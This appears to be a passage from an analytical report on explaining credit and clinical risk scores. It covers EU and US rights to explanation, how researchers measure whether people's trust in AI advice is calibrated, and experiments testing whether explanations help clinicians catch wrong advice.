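The next case settled what an explanation must contain. A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna wanted the company to disclose her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that would have produced the same value. The expert also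 wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that the customer could check the answer.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the automated decision-making mechanism and its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets that standard. The court reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

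The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. In such a counterfactual explanation, the lender might tell the invented applicant that it would have approved her if she had been using 60% of her card limit and everything else had been the same. This is much more detailed than the American notice, which could give only "share of card limit in use" as the reason. However, the court did not prescribe a method for choosing among several true counterfactuals.

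Companies can still claim trade secrecy, but they must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides by weighing the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right of access. National law cannot exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule. This review also partly addresses the problem of false explanations, because an official can compare the explanation with the calculation.

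### The AI Act and decisions with a person involved

A lender whose officer makes a real decision may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can still apply, because it covers decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if a person took part. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give her that right.

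The AI Act's right to an explanation covers most of the uses listed in Annex III and no others. The list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so a customer whose payment is blocked as suspected fraud can't use this right to obtain reasons. The GDPR might still help, but only if the refusal was fully automated and had a serious enough effect, which may be hard to show for one declined purchase. American law offers little more, since Regulation B doesn't require notice for most refusals to authorise a card payment at the point of sale. One argument for these gaps is that detailed reasons could teach fraudsters how to avoid detection, but the gaps also mean that an honest customer may never learn which detail looked suspicious.

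Article 86 will apply to few hospital risk scores. It applies only to systems listed in Annex III, which include those for emergency patient triage. Many clinical systems are high-risk because they are medical devices that require an outside safety assessment, and Article 86 doesn't cover them.

The Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from those duties, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so it probably has little practical effect on lenders before December 2027.

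Other articles in the Act concern the professionals who use the system. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems clear enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known limits. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities, override it and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Both articles would help a loan officer, whereas the American refusal notice is addressed only to the applicant.

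### Doctors and the test of independent review

In the United States, an explanation can affect whether clinical software counts as a medical device at all. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some decision-support software from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
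- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on them.

For the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe the intended patients, the inputs, the logic of the algorithm, the data behind it and the results of clinical testing. The software should also alert the doctor to missing or unusual inputs. A SHAP chart could supply part of this information, but it would not show whether the model had been accurate for patients like hers.

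The FDA's 2022 guidance excluded risk scores for a specific disease or condition from the exemption, however well the software explained them. In January 2026, the agency replaced that guidance with a more lenient version. It now generally doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The new version also appears to leave room for some risk scores, particularly for longer-term risks. A ward alarm that predicts deterioration within hours is still likely to remain a device, because a doctor who must act on an urgent alert at once can't first review the basis for it.

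The exemption creates an awkward incentive, because a developer that makes its software's reasoning open to review can avoid FDA examination of the product, including its evidence of performance. This makes sense if doctors use the information to catch errors. But the exemption depends on whether the developer intends the software to let doctors review its reasoning, and the statute doesn't require proof that they do so or do it well. A doctor who read the pneumonia model's asthma rule, for instance, might still not have known why it was misleading.

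A separate federal rule covers patient record software. Since January 2025, it has required developers of certified record systems that supply predictive tools to give users access to 31 items of information about each tool. These include its purpose, the uses its developer warns against, the data used to build it, how it performed in testing and the plan for updating it. From this information, a hospital could learn that a deterioration score had never been tested outside the place that built it, but not why one patient scored 97.

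In December 2025, the health department proposed removing that rule, which it called a "model card" requirement, as part of a wider reduction in the certification rules. Developers must still comply with it unless a final rule repeals it.

### Reasons, performance and trust

The duties divide fairly cleanly between reasons for one decision and evidence about the system as a whole.

| Rule | Who gets the information | Reasons for one decision | Evidence of performance |
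|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Applicant | Yes | No |
| FCRA key factors | Applicant | Yes, for the credit score | No |
| GDPR Article 15 | Person affected | Yes, if the decision is automated | No |
| AI Act Article 86 | Person affected | Yes | No |
| AI Act Article 13 | Organisation using the system | Help with interpreting the output | Yes |
| FDA exemption | Health professional | Yes, the basis for the recommendation | Recommended in guidance |
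| Health-record rule | Health professional | No | Yes |

Someone who receives accurate reasons under the first four rules can't tell from them how often the model is wrong. A doctor with the information in the last row knows more about the model's error rate, but may be unable to spot an error in the case in front of her. Calibrated trust probably requires some of both kinds of information.

None of these rules sets a test of whether users' trust in a score matches its reliability. Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest because it names over-reliance as a risk, but it doesn't set an acceptable rate or a way to measure it. A lender could send refusal notices that fully complied with the law while its loan officer followed every score, including the wrong ones. A regulator would have to compare what officers did when the score was right with what they did when it was wrong to detect this, and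 none of these rules requires a lender or hospital to make that comparison.

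## How researchers measure whether trust is calibrated

Researchers need to know what a loan officer does when a risk score is right and when it is wrong to tell whether her trust in it is calibrated. They usually turn the score into a recommendation, such as "decline", so they can check it against what the borrower later did. Many studies instead measure something easier, such as how much she says she trusts the model or how often she agrees with it.

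### Questionnaires

In a trust questionnaire, people rate how much they agree with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI." Their answers describe an attitude, which may not match their behaviour. A loan officer may distrust a model but still follow it because she has nothing better, or trust it in general but reject its score for one borrower.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a model. About half also saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the words that influenced the model's advice. Trust, measured by questionnaire, averaged about 4.4 out of 7 in both groups. But when people had first answered wrongly and the model was right, those who saw explanations switched to its answer 39% of the time, compared with 30% for the others. That difference is only just statistically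 significant, but researchers who used only the questionnaire would have missed it.

The trust people report is only loosely related to their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between people's questionnaire answers and how often they followed the AI's advice, so the answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

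A questionnaire can measure calibration if researchers compare the answers with the system's performance. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British adults 15 AI predictions each about skin marks, then compared the participants' ratings with the accuracy of the predictions they had seen. For example, if someone expects 80% of the predictions to be right and only 60% are, they have overestimated the system's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

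This is better than asking only how much people trust a system, but participants barely distinguished between trust, trustworthiness and accuracy. Trust can also be calibrated on average without being useful. If 60% of predictions are right and someone gives each one a 60% chance of being right, her trust is calibrated overall, but she can't tell right predictions from wrong ones. The model that gives every ward patient a 5% risk has the same defect.

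### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

In an invented example, a loan officer and a model separately judge the same 100 past applications. Both are right in 55 cases and both are wrong in 15. Only the model is right in 20, and only the officer is right in 10. In total, the officer gets 65 right and the model gets 75.

In the usual two-stage design, which He and colleagues used for their loan experiment, the loan officer decides alone, then sees the model's recommendation and may change her decision. Suppose she reviews 100 applications, and her first decision matches the model's recommendation in 70 of them. She keeps those 70 decisions and switches to the model's recommendation in 14 of the other 30 cases. Her agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the model's, is 84%, but 70% of her decisions already matched before she saw the recommendations.

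The switching rate counts only the initial disagreements, so hers is 14 out of 30, or 47%. This is a better measure of the model's influence, but it counts switches to right and wrong recommendations alike.

Weight of advice measures influence on a numerical estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a loan officer first puts an applicant's chance of default at 10%, sees the model's 34% and settles on 22%, she has moved 12 of the 24 points toward the model's estimate, so her weight of advice is 0.5. The weight is zero if she ignores the advice and one if she adopts it completely. This change would not count toward the switching rate, because both of her estimates are below the lender's 25% cutoff.

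The measure is erratic when the first estimate is close to the advice. Moving from 33% to 36% after advice of 34% gives a weight of 3. It also doesn't show whether the advice deserved any weight. A doctor who always moves halfway towards the score has a weight of 0.5 whether the score is sound or inflated by a mistyped breathing rate.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that separate good switches from bad ones:

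relative AI reliance = cases that end right / all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = cases that end right / all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

Without explanations, the officer adopts 10 of the model's 20 correct recommendations and keeps 6 of her own 10 correct judgments. With explanations, she adopts 14 and keeps 3. The table shows how each measure changes. Its last column shows how many of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) used that measure.

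| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations | Studies using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 71% | 72% | 16 |
| Agreement rate | 84% | 91% | 8 |
| Switching rate | 47% | 70% | 8 |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 53% | 57% | 5 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.50 | 0.70 | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.60 | 0.30 | 9 |

With explanations, the officer accepts four more correct recommendations and three more wrong ones. These changes nearly cancel out, so someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the explanations made almost no difference.

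Both measures leave out the 70 cases where the officer and the model first agree, because agreement doesn't show whether she relied on the model. The over-reliance rate depends heavily on which cases are counted. Without explanations, she switches to a wrong recommendation in four of the 10 cases where she was right and the model wrong, a rate of 40%. Many studies instead count every wrong recommendation that matches the final decision as over-reliance. That gives 19 out of 25, or 76%, although she had already made the same mistake herself in 15 of the 19. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides the four switches by all 30 disagreements, for a rate of 13%.

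Leaving out cases where the person and the score initially agree also misses some of the help that explanations are supposed to give. Suppose a nurse and a deterioration score both wrongly rate a patient as high risk, and the explanation leads her to notice a mistyped breathing rate and correct her rating. Her correction would change neither measure. It would raise final accuracy, so researchers need to report accuracy as well.

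### Following more often or choosing better

When the officer disagrees with the model and has no explanations, she accepts 50% of its right recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones, so she has a slight ability to tell them apart. With explanations, she accepts 70% of both and loses that ability; she could do as well by accepting 70% at random. Her accuracy still rises because she accepts more recommendations and the model is right in two-thirds of the disagreements.

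Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate how often a person follows the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They then ask how well an ideal decision-maker would do if she followed the AI equally often, but always in the best cases for doing so.

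Suppose the loan files contain enough information to settle every disagreement, so that perfect choices would give 85 right decisions. Without explanations, the officer accepts 14 recommendations, which would give 79 right decisions if all 14 were right. She therefore loses six right decisions by following the model too rarely and eight by following it in the wrong cases. With explanations, she accepts 21 recommendations, which could give at most 84 right decisions. She now loses only one by following the model too often, but 12 by following it in the wrong cases.

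If the files contain nothing that separates the model's mistakes from its correct recommendations, the officer should follow it every time. She would get 75 right, more than in either version of the experiment, with a relative self-reliance of zero. Under the usual definition, this would count as over-reliance in 10 cases, even though following the model less often would lower her accuracy. This is a serious problem for risk scores because many of their apparent mistakes are due to chance, as when a patient with a 30% risk stays well. Guo and colleagues avoid it by judging people against what they could have worked out from the information they had. Researchers must then estimate how much people could have worked out, which is hard with few cases.

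Real experiments show similar patterns. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points but did not measurably improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than feature attributions did, but lower relative self-reliance than giving no explanation.

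### The comparison an experiment needs

An experiment on explanations needs at least three versions of the screen: the case data alone, the data with the score, and the data with the score and an explanation. In the invented example, the officer gets 65, 71 and 72 decisions right with these versions. A researcher who compared only the first and last would find a gain of seven and might credit the explanation, although six of the seven came from the score. This comparison can also hide harm. If the officer got only 68 right with the explanation, she would still do better than with the data alone, but worse than with the score and no explanation.

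In an experiment by Scott Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthetists used records of past operations to judge whether a patient's blood oxygen would fall too low, either unaided or with a risk score and SHAP explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues object that no anaesthetist saw the score alone, so the results were good evidence for the system as a whole but not for the explanations.

Ideally, a fourth version shows a meaningless explanation, such as another applicant's chart, as a placebo. People may decide differently just because a chart makes the score look more scientific, or because they slow down to read it. If the officer also gets 72 right with the meaningless chart, the reasons in the real one probably made little difference. In their fraud experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues tested random and irrelevant explanations as well as three real explanation methods, and also showed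 some cases with only the score or only the data. Researchers can do this safely with past cases, but a hospital could hardly show false reasons to doctors treating patients.

### Realistic cases and costs

Bad outcomes are rare, so researchers often include a higher share of them in a test to learn more from each participant. In an earlier experiment at the online retailer that Amarasinghe and colleagues studied, half the sampled payments were fraudulent, compared with an actual rate of 15% in the review band.

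Suppose an explanation makes analysts more suspicious, so they catch 80% of frauds instead of 60% but decline 20% of honest payments instead of 10%. The table shows the effect on 1,000 payments of $100 each, using the earlier costs of $300 for an approved fraud and $80 for a declined honest payment.

| Change caused by the explanation | Half the payments are fraud | 15% are fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | +100 | +30 |
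| Honest payments declined | +50 | +85 |
| Accuracy | +5 points | −5.5 points |
| Money saved | $26,000 | $2,200 |

The same explanation improves accuracy in the artificial sample and reduces it in the realistic one. It still saves the retailer money in the realistic sample, because approving a fraudulent payment costs nearly four times as much as declining a legitimate one. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore replaced accuracy with percent dollar regret, the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of the revenue perfect decisions would have earned.

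Researchers can distort the model's accuracy in the same way. Schemmer and colleagues used a model that was 86% accurate, but chose reviews so that half its advice was wrong, which let them observe many reactions to bad advice. Their final accuracy figures don't show what accuracy would be at the model's usual error rate, when far more of the advice would be good. The two reliance measures are less affected by the mix of good and bad advice because each covers only one kind of case, though people who see many errors may become warier.

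### Order effects

Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used more than one stage, but a two-stage design can change the behaviour it measures. Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that people over-rely on AI less when they must commit to a judgment before seeing its advice. At the retailer, analysts see the score from the start, so a two-stage experiment could make them look less reliant on it than they are at work.

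Researchers could show one group the score immediately and have another group work without it. This avoids making people answer before they see the score, but it shows only the average effect, because nobody knows what a particular analyst would have decided without the score. Researchers could also have participants judge every case alone and later judge the same cases with the model, though participants might remember their first answers.

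The order of cases matters too. A doctor whose first three alerts are false may discount the fourth, even if the score is usually reliable. Ventura and colleagues showed each person's cases in random order and found that the set of 15 cases a person saw affected calibration more than what the researchers had told them about the system. If each participant uses several versions of the screen, the order of the versions should also vary. Otherwise, researchers may credit an explanation that always comes last with improvement that came from practice.

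### Participants and measures in published studies

Experiments tend to have either many participants or expert ones. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, which had about 309 participants on average. In 20 of them, the participants were lay people, mostly recruited online. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies, 75 of which mainly involved people with medical training, including students. These studies had 34.5 participants on average across all 82, and 51% of the purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. The share with medical training is high partly because the review excluded 18 papers whose participants lacked relevant knowledge.

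Researchers can use lay participants to learn how a chart affects someone who knows little about the task, but not whether a doctor would notice an implausible breathing rate, which is where an explanation is most likely to help.

Small studies can easily miss small changes. Researchers would need about 32,000 decisions with each version of the screen to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 71% and 72% accuracy at the usual significance level. About 450 per version would be enough to detect the much larger changes in the two reliance measures. Both figures assume that every decision is independent, so they are too low when the same few people make all the decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues collected 500 decisions per version from three analysts.

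It is unclear how many studies measure trust but not reliance. Raees and Papangelis included only studies with an objective measure of appropriate reliance, and excluded several that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching. Even among the included studies, 13 measured over-reliance but only eight measured under-reliance. Nine also asked about trust. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues write that most evaluations of explanations focus on understanding, trust and performance. A study could report all three without showing whether people followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

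## Experiments with clinicians

Clinicians often follow a risk score more closely when it comes with reasons that make medical sense to them. It is less clear whether those reasons help them catch wrong scores, because few experiments with risk scores record what clinicians do when the score is wrong. Most of the evidence on how clinicians respond to wrong advice comes from studies of diagnosis, usually from images.

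### Blood products before surgery

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) shows the increase in reliance most clearly. The experiment involved 63 surgeons and physicians who had all prescribed blood products before operations. They made a decision about each written case, saw the result from a decision-support system and then decided again. Each doctor used three versions of the system, in varying order. One showed only the result, one added a SHAP chart, and one added both the chart and a clinical interpretation.

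| Average for the 63 doctors | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust questionnaire | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

The first two rows are averages calculated from the published results for each grade of doctor. Doctors moved about halfway from their first decision to the system's when they saw the result alone, and nearly three-quarters of the way when they saw it with the clinical interpretation. They did not find the fuller screens any more complex than the plain one.

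The experiment measured how much doctors accepted the advice, so it did not test how they handle wrong advice. It also cannot show whether the SHAP chart was needed, because no version gave the clinical interpretation without the chart.

The results by department show that questionnaire answers can be a poor guide to behaviour. Questionnaire trust scores rose by similar amounts among surgical doctors (from 25.1 to 30.9) and emergency doctors (from 24.5 to 31.4). But the weight of advice nearly doubled among emergency doctors, from 0.43 to 0.83, and rose only from 0.48 to 0.58 among surgical doctors. Both groups were small, and the surgical doctors' change in weight of advice could easily be due to chance.

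Senior doctors were not clearly less open to persuasion. They gave the plain result the least weight, 0.34, but when it came with the full explanation, they gave it as much weight as the trainees did.

A large shift in an estimate does not always change what a doctor does. When British general practitioners saw risk estimates from QCancer, the cancer tool described earlier, their inclination to refer the patient changed in 26% of cases, but they reversed their decision in only 3%.

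### Three kinds of explanation for a ward score

Brown and colleagues asked 39 nurses and doctors to compare attributions, counterfactuals and rules as explanations for a model that predicts deterioration on the ward. For each of five invented patients, the clinicians ranked the five signs they thought most important. They then saw the three explanations in random order and could revise their ranking after each. They also rated their agreement with statements, such as that the explanation had increased their trust in the prediction, from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

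| Average result | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Signs moved in the ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Positive written comments | 15 of 24 | 4 of 23 | 5 of 25 |

Attributions came first on every measure, and the researchers recommend that developers give them priority. The result is reasonable as a finding about what clinicians like, but the effects were modest. The average trust ratings lie between "neutral" and "agree somewhat", and a typical explanation moved less than one sign in the ranking. The ranking task also favoured attributions, since a chart that sizes each sign by its importance almost gives clinicians the answer.

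More importantly, no patient in the study was a false alarm. The researchers chose five patients from the riskiest 5% and altered their records to raise the risk further, and a specialist on the team checked that they looked high-risk. More trust was appropriate every time, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the same charts would have raised trust in a false alarm. The study also had no version without an explanation for comparison.

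Doctors rated explanations as more important after using them (1.89, up from 1.50), while nurses' ratings stayed at 1.0. Brown and colleagues suggest this is because nurses follow more fixed protocols and so make fewer decisions that an explanation could inform.

Clinicians may like an explanation because it agrees with them. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports strong support for SHAP in interviews with cardiovascular professionals, many of whom said the charts fitted their clinical experience. One said of the top-ranked blood test, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Another admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Such agreement is some evidence that a model is sensible, but not that a particular score is right. Preference studies also tend to be very small. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer* involved ten clinicians and compared SHAP with two other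 explanation methods for predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care.

### A risk system that was sometimes wrong

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) included wrong predictions in their experiment, reported in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*. They tested AICare, a system in use at Chinese hospitals that predicts whether a dialysis patient will die within a year or whether a woman carrying more than one baby will give birth early. It shows a curve of the patient's risk over time, a ranked list of factors and a recommendation written by a language model. Sixteen clinicians each judged ten past patients, five with AICare and five with only the patient's record.

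The researchers compared accuracy for eight of the clinicians, all from one kidney department. They were right in 29 of 40 judgments (72.5%) with AICare and 25 of 40 (62.5%) without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The five senior clinicians improved from 56% to 80%, and the three junior ones fell from 73% to 60%. The juniors' fall amounts to two answers, which is too few to conclude that experience protects people from bad predictions. The model was right on eight of the ten patients, so a clinician who copied it would have scored 80%. The paper lists five deaths among the ten patients, but the error rates it gives for the model are possible only if there were three.

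Clinicians also reported a lower workload and more confidence in their judgments with AICare, and both differences were statistically significant. They may have become more confident without becoming more accurate. The comparison can't show whether the explanations caused these differences, because clinicians working without AICare saw neither the risk score nor the explanations.

Screen recordings give a better idea of how people used the explanations. Nine senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as three juniors, and moved more often between past trends and current values. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as the seniors testing the model's logic and the juniors using it to organise their own analysis. This fits the interviews, though three juniors are too few to represent junior clinicians.

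### Advice that was wrong by design

In an earlier and much larger experiment, from 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Because they gave likelihoods, their task was closer to reading a risk score than the tasks in most diagnostic experiments are.

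All the clinicians first judged two cases without AI and averaged 73.0% accuracy. They then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw image-based explanations. The table shows accuracy after adding the published changes to the 73.0% baseline.

| Clinicians' accuracy | Without explanations | With explanations |
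|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by far more than the standard model raised it. On these figures, showing predictions without explanations would lower accuracy overall if more than about one in five came from the biased model.

Regulators had hoped that explanations would expose this kind of error. In this experiment, explanations raised accuracy with the biased model by 2.3 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 7.2. The result doesn't prove that explanations were useless, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left more than a third of the harm in place. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says the difficulty is that clinicians have to understand what the explanation is communicating.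 A highlighted region shows a clinician which area the model used, but she must still work out that it was the wrong one.

### Explanation type and confidence on chest X-rays

In 2022, a team led from Johns Hopkins University ran an experiment, published in 2024, that compared two ways of explaining a diagnosis. The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors from internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from what they believed was an AI system. Radiologists had prepared all the advice and explanations, and each participant received six correct diagnoses and two wrong ones. One type of explanation marked the regions of the X-ray behind the diagnosis, and the other showed a typical X-ray of the same condition for comparison.

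| Doctors' results | Marked regions | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on the advice | about 19 seconds | about 23 seconds |

The difference was statistically significant only when the advice was correct, but with so few cases of wrong advice, the experiment could have missed a real effect there. Accuracy was low with wrong advice, but some of the doctors would have made the same mistakes alone. The experiment can't show how many, because the doctors did not record a diagnosis before they saw the advice, and nobody worked without it.

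The researchers also measured how quickly each doctor came to agree with the advice, which they call "simple trust" and this report calls a form of reliance. Marked regions led doctors to agree faster, whether the advice was right or wrong. However, the type of explanation had no detectable effect on how useful doctors found the advice or how confident they felt.

Each piece of advice came with a randomly chosen confidence figure between 65% and 94%. When the advice was right, doctors who were not radiologists did better with marked regions than with examples only if the stated confidence was high, while radiologists did so only if it was low. The researchers suggest that confident, specific advice sways non-specialists, while specialists distrust an example that comes with low confidence. However, they had also drawn tighter boxes and picked more typical examples at high confidence, so the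 pictures may have affected the results more than the stated confidence did.

### Ten clinicians and the age of a fetus

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) looked at how individuals differ. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar in Britain estimated the age of a fetus by eye from ultrasound images. This was unfamiliar, because sonographers normally take measurements. Each person assessed 65 images alone, 65 with an AI model's estimate, and 65 with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with similar parts of scans from the model's training data.

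The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 with explanations as well. The first drop was clear, but the second could easily have been chance. The statistical test treated the stages as if each had different participants, which made it less sensitive to changes within one person, so it could have missed a small real gain. But explanations always came last, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

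Individual participants differed widely from the averages. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with it on every image in both stages. Some made larger errors with explanations. Participants who said the explanations had helped them were generally the ones who improved, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age, experience and attitude to AI, predicted who would improve. Ten people are too few to rule out such a predictor, but for now a hospital would have no basis for choosing which staff should see explanations.

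The model's average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have done better by adopting its estimate every time. Nicolson and colleagues therefore counted reliance as appropriate if a person followed the model when its estimate was better than their own and didn't when it was worse. Reliance was appropriate for 66% of estimates without explanations and 69% with them, again not a reliable difference. With explanations, people still ignored a better estimate about twice as often as they followed a worse one, so they could have gained most by following the model more.

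Explanations did not increase trust either. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, which may be due to chance, while participants' confidence in their own estimates rose very slightly. By the end of the study, participants were less comfortable with using such a model in practice than at the start. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some lost trust because the model's reasons did not match how they judged the images themselves. If so, they differed from the cardiovascular professionals, who liked SHAP because its explanations agreed with their own judgment.

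### Reviews of clinicians' trust

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, found mixed results across ten studies that measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' trust. Five studies reported more trust, three found no effect, and two found that the effect depended on the explanation. The review covers only earlier evidence, since its search ended in March 2023.

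This count makes the case for increased trust look stronger than it is. The largest of the five positive studies surveyed 295 doctors in Taiwan and found that those who considered AI results more explainable were more inclined to use them, which is an association between two opinions. Another did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. The studies that found no effect also have flaws. One involved two physicians, and another used radiologists' confidence as a substitute for trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten studies.

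One of the two mixed studies bears more directly on calibrated trust. Its 41 doctors and pharmacists were more inclined to accept chemotherapy recommendations that came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong recommendations. In interviews, several said they would be reluctant to use the tool because some explanations took too much effort to understand. The same team had earlier found clinicians skipping explanations or reading them only to confirm what they already thought.

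In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 imaging studies published up to November 2025. They report that explanations based on examples or on medical concepts improved both clinicians' opinions and their performance in several studies. Attributions, such as heat maps, more often improved opinions alone, and their effect on decisions was less clear. The reviewers consider the evidence fragile and treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

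In the chest X-ray trial, by contrast, doctors did better with boxed regions than with an example. The two findings are compatible because the trial compared one kind of box with one kind of example, both prepared by radiologists, while the review compares results from studies that also differ in their tasks, models and participants. Neither finding is a good reason to prefer examples or attributions for a ward score, where there may be no image to mark.

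### Why the results conflict

The results conflict largely because the experiments could detect different effects. To learn whether an explanation helps clinicians reject wrong advice, researchers need to include some wrong advice and compare how clinicians respond to advice with and without an explanation.

| Experiment | Advice also shown without an explanation | Wrong advice | Effect of the explanation |
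|---|---|---|---|
| Blood products, 2025 | Yes | Not tested | More trust and reliance |
| Ward explanations, 2026 | No | None | More reported trust |
| AICare, 2026 | No | Some | Not separable from that of the score |
| Respiratory failure, 2023 | Yes | Half of the advice | No clear protection from wrong advice |
| Chest X-rays, 2024 | No | A quarter of the advice | Faster agreement with marked regions, right or wrong |
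| Fetal age, 2025 | Yes | The model's ordinary errors | No clear change on average |

Only the experiments on respiratory failure and fetal age meet both conditions, and neither showed a clear benefit from explanations. The most favourable results come from experiments in which clinicians could hardly score worse by following the advice more.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a real gain, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct, partly to keep the study short. Under those conditions, anything that persuades people to follow the advice will improve accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have impaired performance. Studies can include wrong advice without endangering patients, at least in a simulation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe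 explainable AI* (2024), doctors examined a mannequin and prescribed for six simulated patients with sepsis while a researcher played the nurse, so unsafe recommendations could harm nobody.

Earlier work on antidepressants gives a more direct reason to include errors. According to Nicolson and colleagues, it found that explanations of incorrect predictions made clinicians' treatment choices worse. The skin-disease experiments described above found a similar effect in people without medical training, but not in doctors.

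The results also depend on which outcome is measured. An explanation can raise trust without changing reliance, as it did for the surgical doctors, or speed up agreement without changing any opinion, as it did on the chest X-rays. Ratings of usefulness may also correlate with one outcome and not another. In the 2023 experiment *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, intensive-care doctors chose doses with no advice, with information from their peers, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus the importance of each input. According to Nicolson and colleagues, the doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced them. In the fetal-age study, people who found explanations helpful did tend to improve. That result concerns accuracy, though, and an explanation can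 strongly influence someone's decisions without making them more accurate.

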